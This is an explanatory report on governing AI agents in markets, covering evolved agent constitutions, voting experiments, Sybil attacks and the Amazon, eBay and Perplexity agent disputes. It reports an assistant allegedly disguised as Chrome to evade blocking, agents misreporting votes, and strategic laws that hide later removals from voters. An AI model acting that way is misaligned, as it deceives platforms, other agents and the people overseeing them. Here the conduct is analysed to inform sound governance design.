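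The researchers used this set-up to measure how often a rule should change. The planner reached 62% of the best known welfare with a tax year of 8 steps, 85% with 64 steps and 90% with 128. A year of 256 steps brought no further gain. The workers needed about 120 steps to adjust their hours, so a planner that changed taxes sooner was judging them by incomplete responses. An operator that revises a limit weekly has the same problem if sellers' agents take a month to adapt.

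The paper's abstract claims that the planner achieves higher welfare than Saez solutions, but the detailed results show the opposite. With seven tax brackets, the planner's rates raised welfare by 93% over current US rates, while a Saez-type schedule raised it by 114%. The researchers found that schedule by testing changes to the planner's rates, so the planner contributed to the larger gain.

The validation is also limited. The workers' starting incomes match the US distribution closely, but the researchers had fitted them to it. They did not check whether the workers respond to a tax change as real people do, and a forecast of a new tax's effects depends on that. An operator that tests rules on copies of its own market's agents has less of this problem if it knows which models its users run.

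Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, is cautious about using reinforcement learning. The methods are sensitive to their settings, depend on accurate simulators, and can settle on a poor policy without any sign of failure. In Rawat's own simulations, exact calculation generally does at least as well as reinforcement learning when the problem is small enough to allow it.

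### Evolving a written constitution

A program can search over rules written in ordinary language as well as numerical rules such as tax schedules. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, call a set of such written rules a constitution. Each rule has a name, a few sentences of guidance and a priority, and the agents follow the applicable rule with the highest priority.

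Six LLM agents in two teams gather wood, stone and gems on a small grid for 40 turns and deposit them in their team's building project. Every ten turns, the simulation removes the agent that has deposited least. This gives agents a reason to sabotage each other, because reducing a rival's deposits helps an agent as much as increasing its own. The score is

*S* = max(0, 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*)

where *P* is how much of the two projects the agents complete, *V* the share of agents that survive and *C* the amount of conflict. Since four of the six agents always go, *S* can't exceed 0.6.

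The search begins with a constitution that tells agents to sabotage and hoard. A language model reads a constitution and its results, then writes a new version, which the program scores in two simulations. Three populations of constitutions evolve separately, and every five rounds the best constitutions move between populations. After 30 rounds, or about 180 simulations, the program keeps the highest-scoring constitution. Kumar and colleagues put the cost at $50–100.

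| Constitution | Score | Projects completed | Conflict | Messages and gifts, as a share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 0 | 26% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0% | 0.9% |

The evolved constitution's first rule is to deposit any needed resource immediately. Another allows agents to broadcast only when they find a rich cluster. Agents told to be helpful and honest spent most of their turns sending messages, sometimes while carrying wood they could have deposited. Under the evolved rules, each agent could predict what its teammates would do and had little to discuss. Concrete instructions in a fixed order worked much better here than general principles, though the best action in this game is nearly always the same.

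The comparison with the constitution Claude wrote isn't entirely fair. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the mechanics and the objective, but the prompt they print doesn't include the scoring formula. The prompt also limits agents to carrying one resource at a time, while the description of the environment sets no limit. Claude had one attempt, whereas the search received a score after every version. A better test would give Claude the formula and as many scored attempts as the search had.

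The winning constitution averaged 0.577 in the two simulations that selected it. Kumar and colleagues include those two among the ten runs used to calculate the figure of 0.556, yet report that none of the ten scored above 0.570. Both statements can't be true, but the gap is far too small to affect the ranking. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether the rules work in other environments or with larger populations, and they used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, to play the agents and write the revisions.

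The search is adaptive, but it produces a fixed constitution that a person can read before it takes effect. The constitution would become adaptive if the operator repeated the search every month and adopted the best result each time.

### Errors in the objective and in the simulated agents

A rule tuned this way can be wrong because the objective leaves something out. Suppose the operator of the heater market tunes the hourly limit on price rises to keep the average listed price low. During a shortage, a very tight limit may lead shops to withdraw their heaters and sell them elsewhere. The average listed price then stays low, which meets the objective, but households can't find a heater. Collecting more price data wouldn't help; the operator would have to measure completed sales as well.

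The weights in an objective matter as much as what it includes. In Kumar and colleagues' score, going from no conflict to the maximum lowers the total by 0.2, the same as completing 40 percentage points less of the projects. If survival stayed the same, a constitution that caused constant fighting would outscore a peaceful one whenever it raised project completion by more than 40 percentage points. The evolved rules are peaceful because peace happened to be productive in this game.

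Even a well-chosen objective can lead to the wrong limit if the simulated agents behave unrealistically. For example, if the agents in the heater simulation never learn to withdraw a listing, a tight limit will seem to produce low prices and normal sales. Zheng and colleagues argue that their method avoids the Lucas critique because the agents adapt to every tax the planner tries. This is true inside the simulation, but the operator still has to assume that real agents will adapt in the same way. Real agents can also influence the data on purpose, as patient buyers do when they refuse a good price to get a lower one later.

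Searching through many rules makes both errors worse, because the search favours whichever rule benefits most from them. Chance has a similar effect. Suppose 90 constitutions are equally good and the score of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.05, as it did for the "helpful, harmless and honest" rules. If the program scores each constitution twice and picks the one with the highest average, the winner will seem about 0.09 better than it is.

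Testing the winning rule again in new simulation runs removes the effect of chance, but it repeats any mistake in the simulation. To find those mistakes, the operator can test the rule against agents built on other models and agents trained to profit from it. The operator can then try the rule on a small part of the market and track outcomes that the objective leaves out, such as complaints and withdrawn listings. During the trial, the operator should keep the old rule ready to restore.

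## Who should be able to change the rules?

In the methods for adjusting rules automatically, a person chose the objective and a program revised the rules. The agents subject to the rules had no say. The operator of the heater market could keep the power to change the rules, let the shops' agents vote on changes, or divide the power. For example, the agents could set the hourly price limit, while only the shops' owners could change who votes.

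In 1962, the economists Buchanan and Tullock distinguished choosing rules from making choices under them. Ghoroghi (2026) recounts in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* that people who disagree about particular outcomes may still agree on how to make later decisions, because they don't yet know which side they will be on. A shop that can't tell whether it will run short of heaters next winter has reason to want a fair procedure for setting limits in a shortage. Once the shortage begins, the shops with full warehouses will want a loose limit.

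### Ostrom's principles

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations. In 1990 she set out eight principles that the lasting institutions tended to share:

- The resource and its users have clear boundaries.
- The rules fit local conditions.
- Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
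- Someone who answers to the users monitors the resource and their behaviour.
- Sanctions are graduated, so they start small and grow with repeated violations.
- Users can settle disputes cheaply.
- Outside authorities respect the users' right to make their own rules.
- Large systems have several layers of organisation, each with its own tasks.

The Cournot market's escalating warnings, fines and suspensions are graduated sanctions, and a cap of half of each fishery's capacity fits local conditions. But the agents in those examples did not help write the rules.

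In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) use the eight principles as a checklist for a system of AI agents. They also summarise Ostrom's laboratory experiments, in which groups shared a resource. Efficiency was 37% when members couldn't communicate and 97–100% when they could talk repeatedly and impose sanctions they had chosen. They cite further evidence that people comply more with rules they made themselves than with identical rules imposed by someone else. This effect is hard to test separately, because a group that makes its own rules normally discusses them first, and discussion can help by itself.

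LLM agents don't always respond to sanctions as people do. According to Ruan and Zhang, LLM agents in a 2025 replication reached full efficiency when they could make agreements and sanction each other, but failed when they could only talk. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no benefit from sanctions for LLM agents. When players could pay to punish each other, people's final contributions to a common pool rose by about 12 tokens, while LLM agents' fell by between 0.25 and 2.32. People also seem to want sanctions. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites a 2006 experiment in which people moved voluntarily to groups that had them.

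### Rules from a designer or by vote

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared the two sources of rules. Six agents, all running GPT-OSS-120B, played under one of three regimes. The first had no constitution. In the second, the agents started with a blank constitution, and every ten turns each could propose up to two amendments, which passed by simple majority without debate. In the third, the agents received a fixed constitution that an evolutionary search had found.

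The agents played in a grid world like the one in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, in a market where they swapped goods to reach private goals, and in a public goods game. In the public goods game, each player receives 10 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among all players. If all six players contribute everything, each gets 15. If one player keeps its 10 tokens while the others contribute everything, it ends the round with 22.5 and the others get 12.5 each. Players can also spend a token to take three from another player. Every ten turns the simulation removes the worst performer, which in this game is the poorest player, so contributing alone is dangerous.

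The score also comes from Kumar and colleagues. It rises with productivity and survival and falls with conflict. Each figure in the table is the average of ten runs.

| Environment | No rules | Rules by vote | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The evolved rules did best in the first two environments. Rules chosen by vote did significantly better than no rules only in the public goods game. In trading, the differences were no larger than chance would produce. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that trading has no general rule to discover, because a good trade depends on what the two parties want.

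The evolved constitution for the public goods game has three short rules: contribute 10 tokens every round, spend one token to punish a player that contributed less, and announce that you will contribute. The rules that agents voted for read more like policy documents. The best-scoring group required each player to contribute between 1% and 10% of its wealth and promised transfers to the poorest players whenever inequality passed a threshold, but no software carried out the transfers.

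The comparison favours the designer. The search ran for 30 rounds with the scoring formula in its prompt. The agents in the public goods game had four meetings to build a constitution from scratch, and the prompts for their proposals and votes didn't include the formula. A designer in a real market would rarely know so much more than the agents about what counts as success.

### When contributing stops paying

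Niranjani and colleagues did another 90 runs, for a total of 180, in which they varied the multiplier and left the evolved constitution unchanged. At a multiplier of 1, contributing only moves tokens between players. At 0.75, it destroys a quarter of the tokens contributed, so the group does best if everyone keeps everything. The table gives the scores, followed in brackets by the average tokens a player earned per round while still in the game, calculated from the reported productivity.

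| Multiplier | No rules | Rules by vote | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 (9.5) | 0.380 (11.3) | 0.470 (14.8) |
| 1.0 | 0.422 (8.7) | 0.465 (9.7) | 0.475 (10.0) |
| 0.75 | 0.513 (8.4) | 0.536 (8.8) | 0.477 (7.5) |

Without rules, players earn less as the multiplier falls, but their score rises because the formula divides their wealth by what they would earn with full contribution, which is 15 tokens a round at the highest multiplier and 7.5 at the lowest. Agents that obey the evolved rules therefore score about 0.475 whatever the multiplier. Scores can only be compared within a row. In the bottom row, the evolved constitution was clearly the worst, since players earned 7.5 tokens a round when they could have kept 10.

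Niranjani and colleagues conclude that agents that vote on their rules adapt them to the incentives they face. Their figures only weakly support this. At a multiplier of 1, neither contributing nor keeping changes the total number of tokens, so only punishment can bring the average below 10. Groups without rules averaged 8.7, which means they spent about 58 tokens per game on punishing each other, compared with about 11 in groups that voted on rules. The paper's appendix lists conflict as zero in all these runs, but the scores are lower than they would be with zero conflict, by almost exactly the number of tokens this much punishment would use up.

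By the same arithmetic, when the multiplier was 0.75, groups without rules appear to have contributed almost nothing, which was the right choice, while groups that voted on rules still contributed about a third of their tokens. The voting groups earned more because they wasted less on punishment.

Niranjani and colleagues claim that no group in the 30 main voting runs proposed punishment, but this is true only of punishment by other players at their own expense. In 29 of the 30 runs, the agents adopted penalties, such as a 5% deduction, to be applied by an authority that didn't exist. The researchers think a self-governing group is reluctant to punish its own members, but the agents may instead have assumed that the environment would enforce whatever they wrote. In the ten trading runs, the agents had no action for punishing anyone anyway.

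The agents hardly ever used the punishment rule in the evolved constitution, so it is also unclear how much the rule mattered. The threat was large enough to work, since a player gains 7.5 tokens by keeping its 10 but would lose 9 if three players punished it. But the plain instruction to contribute may have been enough, and only a run without the punishment rule could show whether it was.

Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, found a similar gap in 40 constitutions that language models drafted for an imagined community of AI agents. Of 86 clauses about terminating an agent, 27 required due process or adjudication without naming an adjudicator. An operator that lets agents write rules should tell them which penalties its software can apply, and reject any rule that relies on other penalties.

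### A fishery where agents write the laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) avoided this problem by having agents write laws as Python programs that the environment runs. Five agents share a lake for 12 rounds, and the fish again double after each harvest. Each agent needs 7 fish a round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. In the abundant version, the lake's capacity stays at 100, so it can yield 50 fish a round, more than the 35 the agents need. In the two harder versions, the capacity falls to 65 or 56. At 56, the lake yields 28 fish a round, enough for only four of the five agents.

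After each harvest the agents discuss the situation, and each may propose a law that changes catch limits, penalties, savings, the common treasury or who belongs to the group. Software runs the law on a copy of the lake and rejects it if, for example, it creates fish from nothing. The agent that proposed it can then try twice to repair it. The other agents read a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects, and then vote. A law that wins a majority runs every round until the agents amend or repeal it.

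Rehm tested eight models from four companies, with five runs each. The main measure of success was whether the group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, though a group could still succeed if it removed members on purpose. Under abundance, the share of runs that succeeded rose from 52.5% without laws to 75.0% with them. Only the group with laws succeeded in 12 matched pairs of runs, and only the group without laws succeeded in three. The *p*-value is .035, or .211 after correcting for the study's six comparisons, so the improvement could be due to chance. The change also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five, GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded every time with or without laws, and Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes to one.

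Laws made almost no difference under severe scarcity. Three variants of that version helped more.

| Severe scarcity | Groups that lasted without starvation |
|---|---|
| No laws | 0% |
| Laws by majority vote | 2.5% |
| One agent enacts laws alone | 15.0% |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Majority vote, with 100 fish in the treasury | 27.5% |

### The vote as the bottleneck

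The agents proposed laws that removed members but rarely passed them. Across the three versions of the lake, they made 2,171 proposals and enacted 531. They passed 35% of proposed catch limits, but 1.6% of proposals whose list of effects named someone the law would remove immediately.

Many of these proposals would have removed more agents than necessary. Under severe scarcity, removing one agent would have brought demand down to what the lake could yield, but 91 of 118 such proposals would have removed two or more. Only one of the 91 passed. Agents due for removal voted yes 6% of the time, and even those that would have stayed voted yes only 18% of the time.

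With a single ruler, no vote could block a removal. The ruler enacted every removal that was proposed, and the software prevented any law from removing the ruler. Only 6 of 40 groups succeeded, four of them run by Qwen 3.5 122B. The rulers also made slightly fewer laws than the voting groups, about 3.3 per run compared with 3.7, so the vote wasn't the only obstacle.

Extended reasoning and the treasury worked in different ways. Reasoning agents passed about 10.6 laws per run, and all 11 of their successful groups had removed members. This is a little surprising, because *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models tend to free-ride in public goods games. With a full treasury, ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five agents. The shortfall is at most 7 fish a round, or 84 over the game, so the treasury's 100 fish could cover it. But the agents still had to pass a law to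 distribute them, and 29 of the 40 groups failed.

### Voting for a removal that comes later

Some laws remove an agent only if a condition holds, such as the stock falling below a set level. If the condition isn't met on the day of the vote, the list of effects doesn't include the removal. To test whether this omission affects votes, Rehm took one law from a run and changed only the timing of the removal. Voters approved the law on 8% of ballots when the list named the victim and on 55% when the removal came later. If five agents voted independently at these rates, the law would win a majority about 0.5% of the time in the first case and 59% in the second.

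When the removal came later, two-thirds of the voters mentioned it in their reasons, so they weren't simply unaware of it. Giving them the full program instead of the summary lowered approval of both versions but left a large gap, with 4% approving immediate removal and 35% approving later removal. When a sentence told them whom the law would eventually remove, approval fell from 55% to 33%. An immediate removal that appeared only as "1 agent: REMOVED" won 15% approval, which suggests that anonymity mattered less than timing.

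If voters see only a preview based on current conditions, a strategic agent can pass a rule that they would reject if they knew its later effects. In the heater market, a shop could propose a fee that starts once a seller has more than 500 sales a month. If its rival has 450, a preview based on today's sales would show no effect. The operator should test each proposed rule under a range of possible future conditions and show voters who would lose in each of them.

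Votes also depended heavily on the prompt. In another test under severe scarcity, 91% of agents accepted their own removal when the prompt had a sentence saying they had a duty to the community, but only 2.5% did when the sentence said to act in their own interest. In a market, a shop's owner writes the agent's prompt and will normally ask for self-interest. An operator therefore can't assume that agents that make public-spirited laws in a simulation will also do so when they represent competing firms.

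Another result fits Ostrom's emphasis on fair procedure. Approval of removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when voters were told that a removal requires a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, but by only 10 points when they were told that the removed agent would not survive.

### Making some rules harder to change

In Rehm's fishery, three agents can vote to remove the other two and then decide everything themselves. The software requires only that at least one agent remain. A majority that can change who votes can make itself permanent, which is a good reason not to let it change the membership rules.

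A rule is entrenched if it is harder to change than ordinary rules, for example because a change requires a larger majority, a second vote after a delay, or the consent of another body. Ghoroghi defines a constitution for AI agents as a set of entrenched, higher-order rules that bind every agent, govern how lower rules change, and are enforced by mechanisms separate from the agents. He notes that older normative systems could represent several levels of rules but included no theory of which rule belongs at which level, or how hard it should be to amend.

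Suppose five agents vote on an amendment, and each independently has a 60% chance of supporting it. The amendment passes 68% of the time if it needs three votes, 34% if it needs four and 8% if it needs all five. But agents that run the same model may not vote independently. If all five always vote alike, the amendment passes 60% of the time under every threshold, so requiring a larger majority gives no extra protection. Ricaud and Galushko found that six families of models had recognisable preferences when they wrote constitutions. One family devoted half of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, while another devoted 12%. An operator could require support from agents that run on different models, although those models may share training data and tendencies.

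Entrenchment delays good changes as well as bad ones. With a multiplier of 0.75 in the public goods game, the rule to contribute everything costs each player 2.5 tokens a round. If an amendment needed two votes ten rounds apart, the delay would cost each player 25 tokens.

### Dividing the powers

Ruan and Zhang propose giving different powers to agents, software and people. Agents write rules for particular tasks, including budgets, deadlines and quality standards. These rules are smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that run as written. Ordinary software carries out the work within the contracts, and people decide disputes and sanctions. Every agent has a human owner who has put down a deposit and can lose it.

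The contracts have three levels:

| Level | What it settles | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | The economy's purpose, the agents' identities, the division of powers | People only |
| Procedural | How to legislate, carry out work and judge disputes | People only |
| Operational | Tasks, budgets, deadlines and quality standards | Agents, by vote |

In this design, the agents decide what work gets done but can't rewrite the standards by which others judge them. A proposal needs at least five sponsors, and at least 60% of the agents must vote. Each agent ranks all the proposals, and the one that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons wins. Software then checks the winner against the foundational contracts and builds the new contract from a template, so a proposal that breaks a foundational rule never takes effect.

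The template guards against hidden conditions like those in the fishery, because an agent can only fill in the template's fields. It also limits what agents can invent, because a template has to exist before an agent can use it. Without that limit, the agents in the fishery could create a welfare scheme that the experimenter hadn't thought of.

Separating powers helps only if different parties hold them. The design trusts the software agents that run debates and turn decisions into contracts. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that if the human judges are corrupt and most of the voting agents are hostile, nothing else in the design can stop them. They also estimate that the system would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700 until someone adjusted its fees.

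Nobody seems to have tested whether agents comply more with rules they make themselves. Ruan and Zhang planned experiments with 50 to 1,000 agents, but Rehm noted in September 2026 that they had reported no completed evaluation. The planned test wouldn't settle the question anyway, because it compares rules that contracts enforce with rules that appear only in prompts, so any difference could come from the enforcement. A cleaner test would give two groups the same rules and enforcement but let only one group choose the rules.

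### Captured and duplicated votes

A vote among AI agents can mean little if one participant can create many voters. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, a term Douceur introduced in 2002. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows signs of the problem. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers traced its more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person.

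A common defence gives new accounts little influence until they have earned a reputation. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) analyses such a system for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. New identities cost almost nothing, so an attacker can create enough of them to gain substantial influence. If a newcomer's vote counts for a hundredth of an established agent's vote, 10,000 new copies of an agent have as much influence as 100 established agents. A waiting period only delays an attacker who is willing to wait.

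The operator could also look for accounts that vote alike. Ruan and Zhang would flag pairs of agents whose rankings are unusually similar and delay a proposal if such a group could decide the result. Their planned test uses five agents that submit identical rankings, which is the easiest case to detect. They concede that a group coordinating only on the most important votes might never be caught. Honest agents that run the same model may also rank proposals in almost the same order. More generally, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that identical reports can come from independent observations, while very different reports can be rewordings of a single observation.

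An attacker may be able to sway a vote without casting extra votes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an experiment in which a few agents argued very confidently and pulled the rest towards the attacker's choice. Small procedural details can also give one agent more influence, even without an attacker. In Ricaud and Galushko's drafting sessions, one character supplied 36% of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a speaker, while most of the others supplied about 15% each. It spoke first in all 40 sessions because its file came first in alphabetical order. A random speaking order, which Ruan and Zhang include in their design, would remove that advantage.

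The same sessions show how easily opposition can disappear. Some included a character whose role was to seek domination over the others. With two of the six model families, that character voted for every clause. With another, it voted against 94% of them, but one vote out of six couldn't block anything. The agent meant to be a neutral secretary also misreported some votes. An operator should count votes in ordinary code and shouldn't treat a unanimous result as proof that the agents considered any objections.

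Giving each registered owner one vote, however many agents the owner runs, would remove most of the gain from copying agents. Owners could still register companies just to vote, but that costs more than copying a program. Votes in proportion to deposits would also make copies pointless, but would give the richest firms control. In the heater market, households far outnumber shops, so with one vote per owner they could vote for a price limit so low that no shop would sell. The operator could instead require separate majorities of shop owners and households, so that neither side could change the limit alone.

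## How do existing platforms and markets set rules for AI agents?

In most marketplaces today, the company that runs the site writes the rules without a vote by agents or their owners, and people accept the rules by continuing to use the site. Amazon and eBay both changed their rules for agents this way in early 2026. The table compares their rules with payment mandates, in which a shopper signs the conditions an agent must respect, and with the price bands of the US stock market.

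| Case | Scope | Who changes it, and how | Enforcement | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's rules for sellers' agents | Same duties for every agent | Amazon, normally with 15 days' notice | Requests to stop, restricted access, account suspension | Amazon's own process, then arbitration |
| eBay's ban on buying agents | Every agent without eBay's permission | eBay, with 31 days' notice in 2026 | Requests to bots, account suspension | Individual arbitration |
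| Payment mandate | One shopper's limits | The shopper, by signing a new one | Refusal of the payment | Ordinary payment dispute |
| Stock price bands | Depends on the stock, its price and the time of day | The exchanges, with the regulator's approval | Blocked trades and pauses | None in time to save a blocked order |

### Amazon's rules for sellers' agents

Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* (2026) changed the company's contract with sellers. Every AI agent that accesses Amazon's services must now identify itself as automated, comply with a new Agent Policy, and stop if Amazon asks. An agent's owner can plan for the first two duties, but the third is much harder to predict because Amazon can tell an agent to stop even if it has followed every published rule.

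Sellers also couldn't tell which programs the rules covered. On Amazon's forum, one asked about software that fetches new orders and sends back tracking numbers, and another asked about a service that claims reimbursements from Amazon. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* (2026) found no official answer to the second question, and no threshold for how automated a program must be to count as an agent. A third seller reported that the announcement's link to the Agent Policy led to the wrong page, although the policy was elsewhere on the site.

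Amazon posted the announcement on 17 February, exactly 15 days before the change. That is the minimum notice in an earlier version of the agreement, which also lets Amazon make some changes immediately, for example to prevent fraud or improve security. A seller who objects has to leave. The notice requirement limits how soon Amazon can change its rules, but not how much. Under the same version, Amazon must give 30 days' notice to end a seller's contract without a reason. With only 15 days' notice, it could instead impose a term that the seller can't meet.

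Fifteen days is also a short time for a shop that has handed its pricing or stock control to an agent. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Have 2 Weeks to Ensure Compliance of Tools They Use* (2026) cites legal advice that sellers should install a "kill switch" in case Amazon orders them to stop using a tool. A switch makes it easy to comply, but the shop still needs someone who can do the agent's work.

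The earlier version of the agreement lets Amazon suspend an account if the seller doesn't correct a serious breach within seven days, or immediately if its controls indicate possible harm to others. Amazon normally gives the reason and explains how to appeal, but it can withhold both if they might help the seller get around its safeguards. The next step is arbitration, where the arbitrator must follow the terms of the agreement, so it is easier for a seller to argue that Amazon broke its own rules than that the rules are unfair. PPC Land also describes a quicker route for sellers in one of Amazon's account programmes, who can challenge three enforcement decisions every six months and expect a response within 48 hours.

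Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) set more exact rules for shoppers' agents. They define an agent as any software or service that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously for a person or organisation. Every request an agent sends to the site must carry a label of the form "Agent/[agent name]". The agent may not imitate human typing, solve CAPTCHAs or evade a block, and it must answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer.

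Software can check for the label instantly, but a program can send the label of an ordinary browser instead. Amazon may limit any agent's access at its sole discretion, so an agent that identifies itself is easy to exclude, while one that poses as a person keeps its access until Amazon detects it. Developers therefore have a reason to break the identification rule unless detection is likely or honest agents get something in return, such as a promise of access. A cryptographic signature, which the internet company Cloudflare has proposed for bots, would make a false identity harder to maintain, but it wouldn't give an agent that expects to be blocked any reason to sign.

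### eBay's ban on agents that buy

eBay told users on 20 January 2026 that it would change its user agreement on 20 February, as Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, reports. The agreement forbids robots, scrapers and "other automated means" without eBay's permission. PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* quotes the new examples: "buy-for-me agents", "LLM-driven bots" and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review".

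Read literally, the clause bans any "LLM-driven bot" that lacks permission, even one that only compares prices. The last phrase suggests that human review would make a purchase acceptable, but it applies only to the "end-to-end flow". Suppose an agent finds a heater on eBay, puts it in the basket and waits for its owner to press "buy". This isn't an end-to-end flow, because a person has reviewed the order, but the agent is still an LLM-driven bot and needs permission.

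E-Commerce Times' *eBay Passes on Agentic Shopping* reports that AI agents may use the site despite the ban if eBay approves them in advance. eBay's approval matters more to a developer than the wording of the ban. Two agents that behave identically can have different rights because only one developer has a deal with eBay.

eBay had already started to keep such agents out before it changed the contract. In autumn 2025 it added "buy for me" agents to its robots.txt file, according to EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision*. A robots.txt file lists the parts of a site that bots should avoid, and eBay's blocks several companies by name, including Perplexity. The file works only if a bot reads and respects it. The user agreement adds a consequence, because eBay can suspend or close the account of a user whose agent ignores the ban.

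eBay replaced the agreement again on 28 June 2026, about four months after the ban took effect. ConductAtlas' *eBay User Agreement* (2026), a page that tracks such changes, describes new introductory sections on the agreement's scope. An agent whose owner stored the February text in its memory would therefore be working from an old contract by July.

### Can a platform keep out an agent that a customer has invited?

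Amazon's dispute with Perplexity tests how far public law backs rules like these. Perplexity makes the Comet browser, whose AI assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon says Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, then restored it and disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026).

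Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI shopping assistant in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon said the assistant posed security risks. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity called the suit an attempt to protect advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it.

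An earlier case favoured Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in 2016, in a case between Facebook and Power Ventures, the federal appeals court for the western United States held that a platform may revoke another company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. On 9 March 2026, a district court barred the assistant from customers' password-protected accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court found the customers' permission made no difference because Amazon hadn't authorised the access.

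The appeals court suspended the injunction in mid-March while it considered Perplexity's appeal, and overturned it on 4 August. It held that the customer, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers when the customer directs the assistant, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. It added that an injunction would "impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). On 10 September the court left that ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the district court.

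In Amazon's case against Perplexity over its AI shopping agent, the court decided only how two laws were likely to apply at an early stage of that one case. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes further than the ruling by concluding that no statute lets sites bar such agents. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court's conclusion rests on the facts presented. The result might differ for an agent that acts without a customer's direction or runs on its developer's own servers. Courts in other parts of the country can also disagree.

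The ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit agents either. Amazon can still try to block them by technical means, and it can enforce its contract with the customer. The Conditions of Use apply to anyone who uses or allows an agent on the site, and they let Amazon close an account at its sole discretion. If the customer is the one accessing the site, the customer is also the obvious person to hold responsible for the agent's conduct. But Amazon may be reluctant to close accounts, because few shops want to punish people for buying from them.

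Any such dispute would probably stay private. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) reports that since 14 August, most customers' claims must go to individual arbitration, and one award doesn't bind the next arbitrator. Amazon seems to have been mainly concerned about mass claims, since it had faced about 75,000 claims over its Echo speakers. But under the change, a customer who loses an account over an agent also can't settle what the rule means for anyone else. The appeals court's opinion, by contrast, is public, so every developer can read it and adjust.

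Amazon also has a commercial interest in which agents it allows. It sold $19.8 billion of advertising in the second quarter of 2026, and an agent that goes straight to a product bypasses the adverts. Amazon also runs its own shopping agents. A rule that excludes rival agents might protect customers' accounts, Amazon's revenue or both. Amazon can exclude an agent on request without explaining which of these it is protecting.

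### Limits that travel with a payment

A shopper can also set limits that don't depend on the platform's rules. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025 with support from card networks and other payment firms, lets shoppers do this through mandates. A mandate is a digital record that a person or firm signs cryptographically, so others can check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it.

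Suppose a shopper wants a quiet heater for at most $120 and won't be available when the agent finds one. In the protocol's 2025 version, the purchase works like this:

1. The shopper signs an intent mandate. It describes the purchase in ordinary language and has an expiry time. It can also name permitted shops and products, or require that the shopper can get a refund.
2. The agent finds a heater for $115. The shop signs a cart mandate with the exact item and price, which commits it to that offer.
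3. The agent sends a payment mandate that refers to the cart. It tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the shopper was present.

If the shopper is present, the shopper signs the exact cart as well, and the agent has much less room for error.

The signature check relies on a hash, a short code that software calculates from the text and that changes if the text does. If the shop raised the price from $115 to $135 after signing, the hash would no longer match and the payment firm could refuse the charge. But a valid signature proves only what each party agreed to, so someone still has to compare the cart with the shopper's limits. Software can compare $115 with $120, but deciding whether the heater is "quiet" takes judgment, and a language model can get it wrong. The checker also has to record that the agent has used the mandate, or the agent could show the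 same $120 mandate to five shops and spend $600.

Each mandate is a rule for one shopper and one purchase, and nobody can change it after the shopper signs. This makes it more predictable for the agent than the site's own terms, which can change during the search. However, a mandate proves only that the shopper has given permission, so an agent with a valid mandate still breaks eBay's agreement if eBay hasn't approved the agent.

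If the agent buys the wrong heater, the shopper can dispute the charge with the bank, and the signed mandates are evidence of what the shopper asked for. They can also count against the shopper. Someone who signed a request for "a quiet heater" will find it hard to show that a moderately noisy one violated it.

### Price bands and trading halts

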